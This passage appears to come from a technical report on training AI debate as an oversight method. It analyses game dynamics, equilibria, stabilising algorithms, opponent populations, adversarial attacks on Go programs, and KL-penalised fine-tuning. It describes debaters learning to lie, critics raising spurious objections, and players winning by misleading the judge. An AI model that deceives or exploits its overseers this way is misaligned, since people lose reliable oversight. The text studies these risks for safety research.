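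The study also found that people who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all participants. A developer could reward the players only for confident verdicts, though this would mean discarding many debates. But the players would then have an incentive to make the judge confident, and nobody has tested whether confidence would still be a good sign of accuracy after they trained to produce it.

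## Why gradient training can circle instead of settling

Even if every equilibrium of a game is honest, players that follow their gradients may never settle at one, because each player's improvement changes what is best for the other. In the simplest example, one player picks a number x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each player repeatedly takes a step of size η along its own gradient:

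$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives $x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$, so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 this is only 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as they were at the start. Each joint step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so the players circle it, and each finite step carries them slightly outside the circle.

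Smaller steps reduce the outward drift but not the circling. With η = 0.01, the players need 10,000 steps to complete about as many laps, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by only 65%. If they take turns instead of moving simultaneously, they circle without drifting outwards. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in their debate runs for "multi-player stability". In the xy game, the same cut would reduce the drift per lap to about a quarter.

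### The biased toy game goes round in a loop

The toy game with a judge biased against true answers (a = 0.4) has the same problem. Spurious objections create an incentive to lie, lies create an incentive to give genuine critiques, genuine critiques create an incentive to tell the truth, and true answers create an incentive to raise spurious objections again.

The *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of learning that comes from evolutionary biology, make this precise. An option's probability grows in proportion to its current size and its advantage over the player's average. If t is the share of truthful answers and g the share of genuine critiques, then

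$$\dot t = 0.8\,t(1-t)(g - 0.125), \qquad \dot g = -0.8\,g(1-g)(t - 0.375).$$

Both rates are zero at the mixed equilibrium, where t = 37.5% and g = 12.5%. From any other starting mixture, the players circle that point indefinitely. If both shares start at 50%, the share of truthful answers swings between about 8% and 77%, and the share of genuine critiques between 0.3% and 52%. An exact policy gradient for a model with two options also multiplies the rates by t(1 − t) and g(1 − g), respectively. This changes the shape of the loop, but the loop still closes.

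The final model's honesty then depends on when training stops. A developer who stops at the top of the loop can report that 77% of answers are true, but stopping half a loop later would leave a proposer that almost always lies.

With a = 0.6 there is no loop, because telling the truth always earns more than lying and t rises steadily. A positive margin therefore also makes the honest equilibrium easier to reach. In the run by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of swinging, as we would expect if the judge's margin was positive on most questions, though other explanations are possible.

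### When learning cycles and when it converges

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that such loops are typical of a large family of learning rules called *follow the regularized leader*. At each moment, a player using one of these rules chooses the policy that would have earned the most so far, after subtracting a penalty for extreme choices. The replicator dynamics belong to this family.

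The theorem covers zero-sum games with two players who learn in continuous time. If some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between the options' accumulated payoffs. In these coordinates, learning preserves the volume of any region of starting points, so the region can't shrink to a point. A second quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the paths bounded. The result then follows from Poincaré's recurrence theorem.

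If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and may cycle among the rest. They are certain to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. The unbiased toy game meets this condition. A real debate probably doesn't, since the judge will have a negative margin on some topics. The players can cycle on those topics even while they play well on others.

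### The average converges, but nobody deploys the average

In the biased toy game, the average over a full loop is exactly the equilibrium. The log-odds of a truthful answer change at the rate 0.8(g − 0.125). They return to their starting value after a full loop, so g averages 12.5% over the loop. The same argument gives an average of 37.5% for t.

A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average policies form an approximate equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret under their learning rules is at most a constant divided by the training time. For replicator dynamics with two options, the constant is ln 2, about 0.69, so after a time of 100 neither player could gain more than 0.014 against the other's average policy. The current policies can still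 be far from equilibrium. For example, at the point in the loop where 52% of critiques are genuine, the proposer could gain 0.20 by switching to the truth.

Chen, Chen and colleagues extended this approach in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) to games with as many moves as there are possible replies. They cite a lower bound on the total regret of an efficient player that has N moves and a tool that finds the best response to the opponent's past play. This bound grows with √N, which is about 10<sup>15</sup> for replies of 100 bits. If the tool adds random noise to the payoffs before it optimises, total regret over T rounds grows only with √(T ln N), and ln N is about 69 for the same replies. But the guarantee still applies to the record of all play, not the last policy, and a language model in training has no tool that reliably finds the best response.

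A developer normally keeps only the last model. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proposes a method for fine-tuning language models by self-play and acknowledges that its theorem covers the average over training, while its experiments evaluate the final model.

Averaging the weights of saved models doesn't solve this, because a model's behaviour isn't a linear function of its weights. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of a truthful answer, and two saved models are truthful 90% and 1% of the time. Choosing between them at random gives 45.5% truthful answers, but a model with the average weight is truthful only 23% of the time. With more weights, the averaged model can even be less truthful than both saved models. If the log-odds are the product of two weights, the pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 98% truthful answers, but their average, (0, 0),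 gives 50%.

To play the average strategy, a developer would have to keep every saved model and pick one at random for each debate, or train a new model to imitate that mixture. Averaging weights is safer when the models are close together. Several remedies below use a running average of recent weights as a reference point.

### How hard equilibria are to find in general

Each player's expected reward in a debate is a linear function of its own policy when that policy is written as a set of probabilities. This makes small games easy to solve, but training can change a language model's policy only through its weights, and the reward is a complicated function of the weights. Even a local equilibrium can be hard to find for such functions.

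Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, compare this problem with ordinary training, where one model minimises one loss. Gradient descent reaches an approximate local minimum of a smooth loss after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, because each step lowers the loss by some minimum amount and the loss can't fall forever. With two opposed players, one player's step can undo the other's, so no quantity has to keep falling. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that for the two-player problem, an algorithm that uses only values and gradients can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

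They also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. An example is finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. Their proof required rules that limited the two players' choices jointly, which is unnatural for separate models. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed that requirement in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*.

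These are worst-case results about functions designed to hide their equilibria, and debate may be much easier. But they affect how Buhl and colleagues divide up the argument that training has reached an equilibrium. A developer needs separate evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium, because two-player training may not get close to one, even though ordinary training reliably gets close to a local minimum.

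In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that in some games, every possible learning rule has starting points from which it fails to reach an equilibrium. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. A related result covers approximate equilibria, with a slack of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

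This theorem matters less for debate than its wording suggests. It covers only rules that are deterministic and have no memory, whereas training samples its data at random and most optimisers use past gradients. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) add in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the proof needs an atypical game and a very strict definition of convergence. Under a looser definition, the rule "move straight towards a particular equilibrium" always converges, though computing its first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues note that some learning rules converge in two-player zero-sum games. The theorem is more relevant to a developer who adds bonuses that make the game no longer zero-sum.

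### Looking one step ahead

In the xy game, the players drift outwards because each reacts to where the other was before the step. If each could react to where the other will be after the step, each step would divide their distance from equilibrium by the factor that now multiplies it, and 1,000 steps with η = 0.1 would bring them about 145 times closer. Neither player knows the other's next position in advance, but there are two common ways to estimate it.

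The *extragradient* method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies it from the original position:

$$\tilde x = x_t - \eta y_t,\quad \tilde y = y_t + \eta x_t; \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\tilde y,\quad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\tilde x.$$

Each step now multiplies the distance by √(1 − η² + η⁴). With η = 0.1, the distance again shrinks about 145-fold over 1,000 steps, but each step requires two gradient measurements.

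The *optimistic* method saves the second measurement by assuming that the opponent will keep moving as it just did:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

This brings the players about 160 times closer. For a policy over a list of options, Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, gives the equivalent update as

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a)\,\exp\!\big[\eta\,(2q_t(a) - q_{t-1}(a))\big],$$

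where $q_t(a)$ is the expected reward of option a against the current opponent.

In the biased toy game, either method would stop the cycling but lead to the mixed equilibrium, where most answers are false.

### Different speeds for leader and follower

Another approach is to let the follower learn faster, so that the leader always faces something close to a best response. If $R_L$ and $R_F$ are the rewards of leader and follower, the updates are

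$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L + \eta_L \nabla_{\theta_L} R_L, \qquad \theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F + \eta_F \nabla_{\theta_F} R_F, \qquad \eta_F \gg \eta_L,$$

or the follower takes several steps for each step of the leader, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for prover-estimator debate.

Having the follower learn faster than the leader helps when the follower has one best response that changes smoothly with the leader's policy. Suppose the leader chooses x to minimise xy − x²/2 − y²/4, and the follower chooses y to maximise it. If the follower stayed at y = 0, the leader would do better the further it moved from x = 0. But the follower's best response is y = 2x, which turns the leader's loss into x²/2, so the leader does best at x = 0. With small steps, the players converge to this Stackelberg equilibrium only if the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader, and at equal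 speeds they spiral away from it.

Different learning speeds don't make the xy game converge, because each step multiplies a suitably weighted distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η<sub>L</sub>η<sub>F</sub>), which is always more than 1. They don't make the biased toy game converge either, because the critic's best response jumps from one extreme to the other when t passes 37.5%. Under the replicator dynamics, when the critic learns ten times as fast, the share of truthful answers swings between 22% and 55% instead of between 8% and 77%, but it never settles at the equilibrium.

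Training the two players at separate speeds is also awkward when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Each update changes the weights both players share, so training the critic can also change the proposer.

### Pulling towards a reference policy

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy acts like friction. In the xy game, suppose each player has a penalty of β/2 times the square of its distance from 0. Each step then multiplies the pair's distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) by √((1 − ηβ)² + η²). With η = 0.1, any β above about 0.05 stops the outward drift, and β = 0.1 turns the 145-fold growth into a 145-fold reduction.

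For policies, *magnetic mirror descent* uses a KL penalty of weight β towards a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \Big[\pi_t(a)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\eta\beta}\;e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\eta\beta)}.$$

It converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, which generally differs from that of the original game.

*Nash-MD* applies a similar idea to *preference games*, in which two copies of a model each write a reply and a judge says which is better. It mixes the current policy with the reference, then improves the mixture against itself:

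$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big[\eta\,P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)\big],$$

where $P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)$ is the probability that the judge prefers reply y to a reply drawn from the mixture. Drawing such a reply from a language model is expensive. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, left Nash-MD out of their language-model tests because they estimated that each configuration would take around a thousand GPU-hours.

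A moving reference can avoid the shift in the equilibrium because its pull disappears once the policy stops moving. DeepNash, a system that plays the board game Stratego, replaces its reference with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals, while Savcı uses a running average. If the reference falls too far behind, it can drag the policy back towards an outdated and exploitable one. In 40 runs on small games, a running average that lagged by 100 steps never caused such a collapse. A copy replaced every 200 steps caused a collapse in 10 of 40 runs. Its lag also averaged 100 steps, but reached 200 just before each replacement. Over the full range of settings, however, the two methods led to collapse about equally often.

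Pulling the policy too strongly towards its running average causes a different failure. In Savcı's larger payoff tables, the policy and its average sometimes moved together and stopped at a point where an opponent could still gain about 0.1.

### Which guarantees extend to neural networks

Most of these methods have proofs for games in which each option has its own adjustable probability. The evidence for neural networks is thinner.

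| Method | Where it provably converges | Evidence for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic steps | Two-player zero-sum payoff tables | General proofs only for starting points near an equilibrium |
| Extragradient steps | Preference games with a KL penalty and a separate weight for each reply | Failed to stabilise a small synthetic game |
| Faster follower | Games where the follower's reward is concave in its own weights, even if the leader's problem is not convex | A neural network's reward does not generally meet the condition |
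| Nash-MD | Preference games with a KL penalty and direct control of the probabilities | Left out of one language-model comparison because of its cost |
| Running-average reference | Payoff tables, from near an equilibrium that uses every option | About as good as periodic copies in small games |

The extragradient proof comes from *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025). Tiapkin and colleagues reported the failure on the synthetic game. They set out to prove convergence for policies controlled by shared weights, starting with plain self-play policy gradient and a KL penalty towards a reference policy. They prove that the last policy converges if the penalty weight β is large enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in the weights. They don't know whether this condition is necessary, but in their experiments with a small β, the policy did not improve steadily.

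Their remedy is to solve a sequence of easier games. Round k adds a penalty for moving away from the previous round's result, $\pi_k$:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\; P_\beta(\pi \succ \mu) - \frac{\beta}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) + \frac{\beta}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

Here $P_\beta$ is the judge's preference with the original KL penalty included, and μ is the opponent. The extra penalty makes each round stable enough for policy gradient to solve, and its pull fades as successive results get closer together. The last policy then converges to the equilibrium of the original penalised game without a minimum β. In practice, the researchers replace the separate rounds with a second set of weights that slowly follows the first,

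$$\theta^{\text{target}} \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\,\theta^{\text{target}} + \kappa\,\theta,$$

and penalise distance from both this target and the original reference. They call this version Nash Prox.

The proof assumes that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from a best response. This rules out traps like the one where a proposer that always bluffs loses reward if it makes a single step of its argument genuine. The assumption holds when each reply has its own weight and for some restricted kinds of shared weights, but nobody has shown that it holds for large language models. The theorem therefore shows how to prevent cycling if there are no such traps, but it doesn't establish that there are none.

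Nash Prox got closer to equilibrium than every other method the researchers tried in a synthetic preference game with a neural-network policy, where they could measure the distance directly. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model, with a judge about half its size. A larger judge preferred Nash Prox's replies to those of two standard methods, Online DPO in 53.4% of comparisons and Online IPO in 56.3%. This suggests that the extra penalty is practical and slightly improves the replies, but a win rate against two particular opponents doesn't measure how much the best opponent could gain.

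Preference games are also simpler than debate, because both players have the same job and reply independently, whereas a critic in a debate responds to what the proposer wrote. Fewer guarantees are available once there is a third player, such as a judge that learns. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that some algorithms for two-player preference games have last-iterate guarantees, but that low-regret self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with more players.

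When one model plays both roles in a debate, a slowly moving target is probably the easiest of these remedies to add. It requires a second copy of the weights to compute the penalty, but no trial steps or separate learning rates. The developer still has to tune how fast the target moves, because a slow target can slow the policy's learning and a fast one does little to damp the circling.

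## Choosing opponents: self-play, past versions and populations

A model in training learns to beat the opponents it meets. A developer can have it play against its current self, old copies of itself, or a population of opponents. This choice affects whether the players keep cycling through the same strategies, and determines which dishonest strategies training ever punishes.

### One set of weights or two

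In self-play with shared weights, one model plays both roles under different prompts. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), where a single model both sets tasks and solves them, adds the losses from the two roles together, with a weight α on one of them. The equivalent update for a debate is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(g_P + \alpha\, g_C),$$

where $g_P$ and $g_C$ are the gradients of the proposer's and the critic's rewards, each taken over that player's own turns.

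Training stops when this sum is zero, even if the individual gradients are not. If α is 1 and raising some weight would improve the proposer's reward at a rate of 0.1 and worsen the critic's at the same rate, the weight doesn't change, although each player could improve its own reward by changing it. A shared model can therefore settle at a point that isn't even a local equilibrium. With separate weights, training settles only where each player's own gradient is zero. A large model can use its prompts to tell the roles apart, which should reduce such conflicts, but Kenton and colleagues say that the roles in their debate runs may still have interfered with each other. Separate weights would have doubled the memory they needed.

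The rewards for the two roles also need separate baselines. Suppose the proposer earns 0.7 on average and the critic 0.3, and the developer subtracts the overall average of 0.5 from both. An average answer then gets an advantage of +0.2 and an average critique gets −0.2, so training reinforces the first and discourages the second even though both are typical for their roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one model as both attacker and defender. It normalises the advantages for each role separately and reports that this was particularly important for good performance.

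Another advantage of shared weights in debate is that the critic has learned everything the proposer has, so the proposer can't easily rely on a fact the critic doesn't know. But the two players also share their false beliefs, and a critic is unlikely to object to a mistake it would have made itself. Two models with different pretraining might catch more of each other's mistakes, though the stronger one might then win whether or not it is right.

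Neither arrangement is guaranteed to converge in general. Freezing the critic would stop the circling, but then the proposer only has to learn one critic's weaknesses. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates against frozen critics did no better than training with no critic.

### A pool of past versions

The developer can also save a copy of each player at regular intervals and draw opponents from both the saved copies and the current players. Only the current players' turns produce updates. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a minimal form of this method by Wu and colleagues, in which a language model plays against its previous version.

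Irving and colleagues worry that two honest agents would forget how to deal with dishonesty. A pool addresses this if it still contains proposers that lied, because the critic keeps practising against them. Storing old models takes few resources compared with training, but the developer has to load and run them, and part of every batch goes to opponents that the current player may already beat easily.

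Training against old opponents can also weaken the proposer's incentive to tell the truth. Critics often concede early in training, and a critic that concedes to everything gives the proposer no reason to prefer the truth. The proposer writes its answer before it sees the critique, so it can't adapt to the critic it has drawn and has to do well on average across the pool. If half the pool always concedes, and the judge accepts true and false answers equally often when they do, the advantage of telling the truth is half what it would be against the other half alone.

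### Fictitious play

The theory behind such pools is *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

Take the toy game with the judge biased against true answers (a = 0.4), whose only equilibrium has 37.5% truthful answers and 12.5% genuine critiques. If each player responded only to the other's latest move, starting from a true answer (T) and a genuine critique (G), play would run through T–S, F–S, F–G and back to T–G forever. Fictitious play from the same start goes differently:

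- In round 2, the proposer has only ever met genuine critiques, so it plays T. The critic has only met true answers, so it plays S. Half of the critiques so far have been genuine.
- In round 3, the proposer compares that 50% with its threshold of 12.5% and plays T again. The critic plays S again, and the share of genuine critiques falls to a third.
- By the end of round 9, only one critique in nine has been genuine. This is below the threshold, so the proposer starts to lie in round 10.

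The critic goes on objecting until fewer than 37.5% of the answers so far have been true, which happens after round 25, and then it returns to genuine critiques. The averages keep swinging, but each swing is smaller than the last. (A player that is exactly indifferent repeats its previous move.)

| Swing | Highest share of true answers so far | Lowest share of genuine critiques so far |
|---|---|---|
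| First | 100% (round 9) | 4% (round 25) |
| Second | 67% (round 57) | 7% (round 102) |
| Third | 54% (round 153) | 9% (round 219) |
| Equilibrium | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Against the best possible critic, the average proposer would score 0.063 below the value of the game after round 9 and 0.016 below it after round 153. But the proposer's latest policy either always tells the truth or always lies, so the guarantee again covers only the average. A better choice of opponents also can't change the equilibrium, where this proposer still lies on most questions.

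For a language model, each best response would be a full training run against a mixture of all earlier opponents, so 153 rounds would take about 300 runs. A developer could take a few gradient steps per round instead, but that is training against a pool of past versions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What noise adds, in theory and in one experiment

The regret bounds of Chen and colleagues depend on the kind of *oracle* a player has, meaning the tool that finds its best response to the opponent's past play. An exact oracle lets the player do what fictitious play does, but the low-regret guarantee needs a *smooth* one, which adds a random amount r(x) to the total payoff of each move x before it picks the best:

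$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big[\sum_{s=1}^{t} u(x, y_s) + r(x)\Big].$$

Here $y_s$ is the opponent's move in round $s$. The noise makes the player less predictable when several moves have done about equally well, so an opponent can't exploit the exact moment the player switches between them.

With N possible moves, the average regret per round after T rounds is bounded by about √(ln N / T), up to an unstated constant. If that constant is 1 and replies are 100 bits long, the bound is 0.26 after 1,000 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 700,000 rounds, each with its own best response.

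The paper's main theorem also bounds *internal* regret, which is how much a player could have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time it played that move. Internal regret matters in games that aren't zero-sum, but bounding it takes T ln(T/δ) oracle calls per round, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, that is 11.5 million best-response calls in total. Ordinary regret is enough for a zero-sum debate and needs only one call per round.

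Chen and colleagues tested the idea of noise on debates between copies of GPT-3.5, which they prompted but did not train. They used 100 reading-comprehension questions from the easier part of the QuALITY benchmark. For up to five rounds, one debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge, also GPT-3.5, couldn't see the passage. After each round, it gave the debaters feedback and the probability it assigned to each answer.

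The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the probabilities the debaters saw, had the debaters sample their replies at a temperature of 0.8 instead of always choosing the most likely next word, or did both. All three versions produced more correct verdicts than debates without noise. Doing both helped most, with one-tailed p-values of 0.045 for the increase in correct verdicts and 0.035 for the drop in abstentions. Because three versions were tested, the increase in correct verdicts would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. More importantly, a prompted model that reads feedback is not computing a best response to the whole history of play, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the theorem would help in training.

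### Response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, try to reach an equilibrium with far fewer best responses. The developer keeps a population of proposers and a population of critics, and repeats four steps:

1. Play every proposer against every critic and record the average rewards in a table.
2. Solve the table for its equilibrium, which is a mixture of the proposers and a mixture of the critics.
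3. Train a new proposer against the mixture of critics, and a new critic against the mixture of proposers.
4. Add both to the populations, and stop when neither new model earns more than the value of the table.

In the biased toy game, suppose the populations start with one truthful proposer (T) and one critic that always objects (S). The best response to S is to lie (F), so F joins the proposers. The table's equilibrium is now F against S. The critic's best response to F is G. Once G joins, the populations contain every strategy in the game, so the table gives the exact equilibrium. This took two rounds, while fictitious play was still far from the equilibrium after 153.

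With exact best responses, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game. When the responses come from training instead, meeting the stopping rule shows only that those training runs found nothing better. PSRO can also take many rounds. Suppose a proposer can hide a flaw in any of 100 steps, and each trained critic has learned to check one step. The proposer can hide the flaw safely until the population covers all 100 steps. A single critic that picked a step at random would do as well as that full population, but a critic trained against a fixed mixture gains nothing by randomising.

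Filling in the table takes less compute than the training, but still a lot. Ten proposers and ten critics make 100 pairings, and 1,000 debates per pairing with eight judge samples each would take 800,000 verdicts. The result is also a mixture of models, which is as awkward to deploy as an average over training.

### League training

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a *league*, which mixes self-play with a population. Its main agents played against themselves and against saved copies of every agent in the league. Other agents, called *exploiters*, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and did not need to be good players in general. The league also saved copies of the exploiters, so the main agents had to keep defending against the exploits they had found.

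A league usually gives each player more games against opponents it tends to lose to. One rule weights each opponent by (1 − p)², where p is the player's chance of winning. A player that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would spend 1%, 28% and 71% of its games on them.

League training has no general proof of convergence. Weighting opponents by how often they win is particularly risky in debate, because the critic that wins most often may be the one best at fooling the judge. The proposer would then train mostly against spurious critiques. That might teach it to defend true answers more clearly, but if the judge sides with the critic often enough, the proposer would learn to abandon those answers.

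### What happened in Go

Go provides the clearest evidence that self-play can leave large weaknesses in a very strong player. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new network solely to beat it.

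Their first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this and trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting specific weaknesses, not by being better at Go.

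*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start some self-play games from hand-made positions with rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

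| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The adversary with the 91% win rate needed 6% as much compute as its victim. It used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, while the others all used variations on the ring.

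The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all of the earlier adversaries, so training on past attacks had prevented forgetting. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. What KataGo learned about one kind of ring also didn't carry over reliably to others that look almost the same to a person.

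Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An opponent that is identical in strength and reasoning may never create the positions that would expose a shared mistake. They suggest PSRO or the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash as remedies, but did not test either.

### How much of this applies to debate

The critic in debate is in the same position as KataGo. It may catch every kind of lie its training partner tells and still miss a kind that a differently trained proposer would find. Good results in self-play don't rule this out, even if both players are very capable.

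Some differences make debate look better. KataGo learned only from games played with its own methods, while a language model starts from a huge body of human text that includes many kinds of bad argument. A developer also doesn't necessarily face an attacker who trains against the deployed critic. The risk during training is that the proposer itself happens to find an argument the critic can't answer, which is less likely than a dedicated search finding one. But it becomes more likely as training goes on, because the proposer earns reward for every such argument it finds.

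Wins are also less informative in debate than in Go. The rules of Go settle who won, so every successful adversary reveals a weakness in its victim. In a debate, the adversary may have won by misleading the judge. A new critic that often wins against a truthful proposer may have learned only to raise spurious objections, so a developer needs correct labels to interpret the result.

Populations also help only if their members differ. The ring strategy beat several other superhuman Go programs without further training, because they had the same weakness. A league of debaters that all started from one language model could likewise share a weakness.

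### What developers use now

Most published self-play for language models uses a single set of weights or a recent copy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that debate and self-play take a lot of compute, and that developers used self-play mainly to generate training data for weaker models. Larger runs have followed, including *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to look for security weaknesses by playing it against a diverse population of defenders. The defenders trained at the same time, and their diversity was meant to keep the model from overfitting to the quirks of any one of them. This work shows that population training is feasible at the scale of a large language model, though its game is not a debate. Some methods with "debate" in their names are not oversight games either. *Learning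 from Self-Debate* (2026), for example, rewards models for matching known answers and doesn't use a judge's verdict.

The nearest thing to a league of debaters is the population of prompts in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025). The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and started with 35 prompts, five for each of seven styles such as rationality, authority and deception. The prompts competed in tournaments, and a judge who couldn't see the source text picked the winner. In each of 20 generations, the researchers dropped the worse half of the prompts in each style and had a language model write variations on the rest.

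In one set of runs, prompts that won more debates also led the judge to more correct answers on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. But those runs used only 10 questions, and one of the seven styles was deliberately inept, which probably inflates the correlation. In another example, rational prompts led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. This would not have appeared in a shorter run, and it's unclear what would have happened in a longer one.

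No published debate experiment appears to have trained language models with PSRO, a full league, or fictitious play with properly trained best responses. The easiest step in that direction would be to add one exploiter to ordinary self-play. The developer freezes the current critic, trains a fresh proposer against it, and checks the winning answers on questions with known solutions. If the proposer wins with false answers, the developer adds it to the pool of opponents the critic trains against. In Go, each such adversary took a lot of compute to train, and training against it protected mainly against similar attacks, so a developer would probably have to repeat this process many times.

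## Choosing the starting model and the penalty for leaving it

Debate training starts from a pretrained language model that gives some answers often and others almost never. Policy gradient can reinforce only the replies a model samples, so the starting model determines which strategies the model samples first. If the developer adds a KL penalty, the starting model also affects where training ends.

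### How the penalty ties the result to the start

For a single prompt, a model trained with a KL penalty of weight β maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big],$$

where r(y) is the reward for reply y and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The reference is usually the model from which training starts, though *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that it doesn't have to be. For any β above zero, exactly one policy maximises this objective, and *EXACT* (2026) gives a short proof that it is

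$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The final probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). This result is older than language models. Control theorists had it by 2007, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

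Take the original toy game and fix the critic at S, so that it always objects. The proposer earns 0.6 with a true answer and 0.5 with a false one. If it starts with a share t₀ of truthful answers, the objective is highest at the share t where

$$\ln\frac{t}{1-t} = \ln\frac{t_0}{1-t_0} + \frac{0.1}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the proposer starts out truthful 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and the proposer ends up truthful 45% of the time. With β = 0.02, training multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the proposer ends up truthful 94% of the time.

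| Truthful at the start | β = 0.10 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

These are end points, so longer training with the same β would not raise them. The proposer at 45% could still gain 0.055 by always telling the truth, but the penalty for moving that far would be larger than the gain.

Penalising the critic as well can make the proposer more truthful. If the critic also learns, starts with half of its critiques genuine, and has the same β of 0.05, the penalty stops it from abandoning genuine critiques completely. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, about 9% of critiques are genuine, which is enough to raise the share of truthful answers from 45% to 70%.

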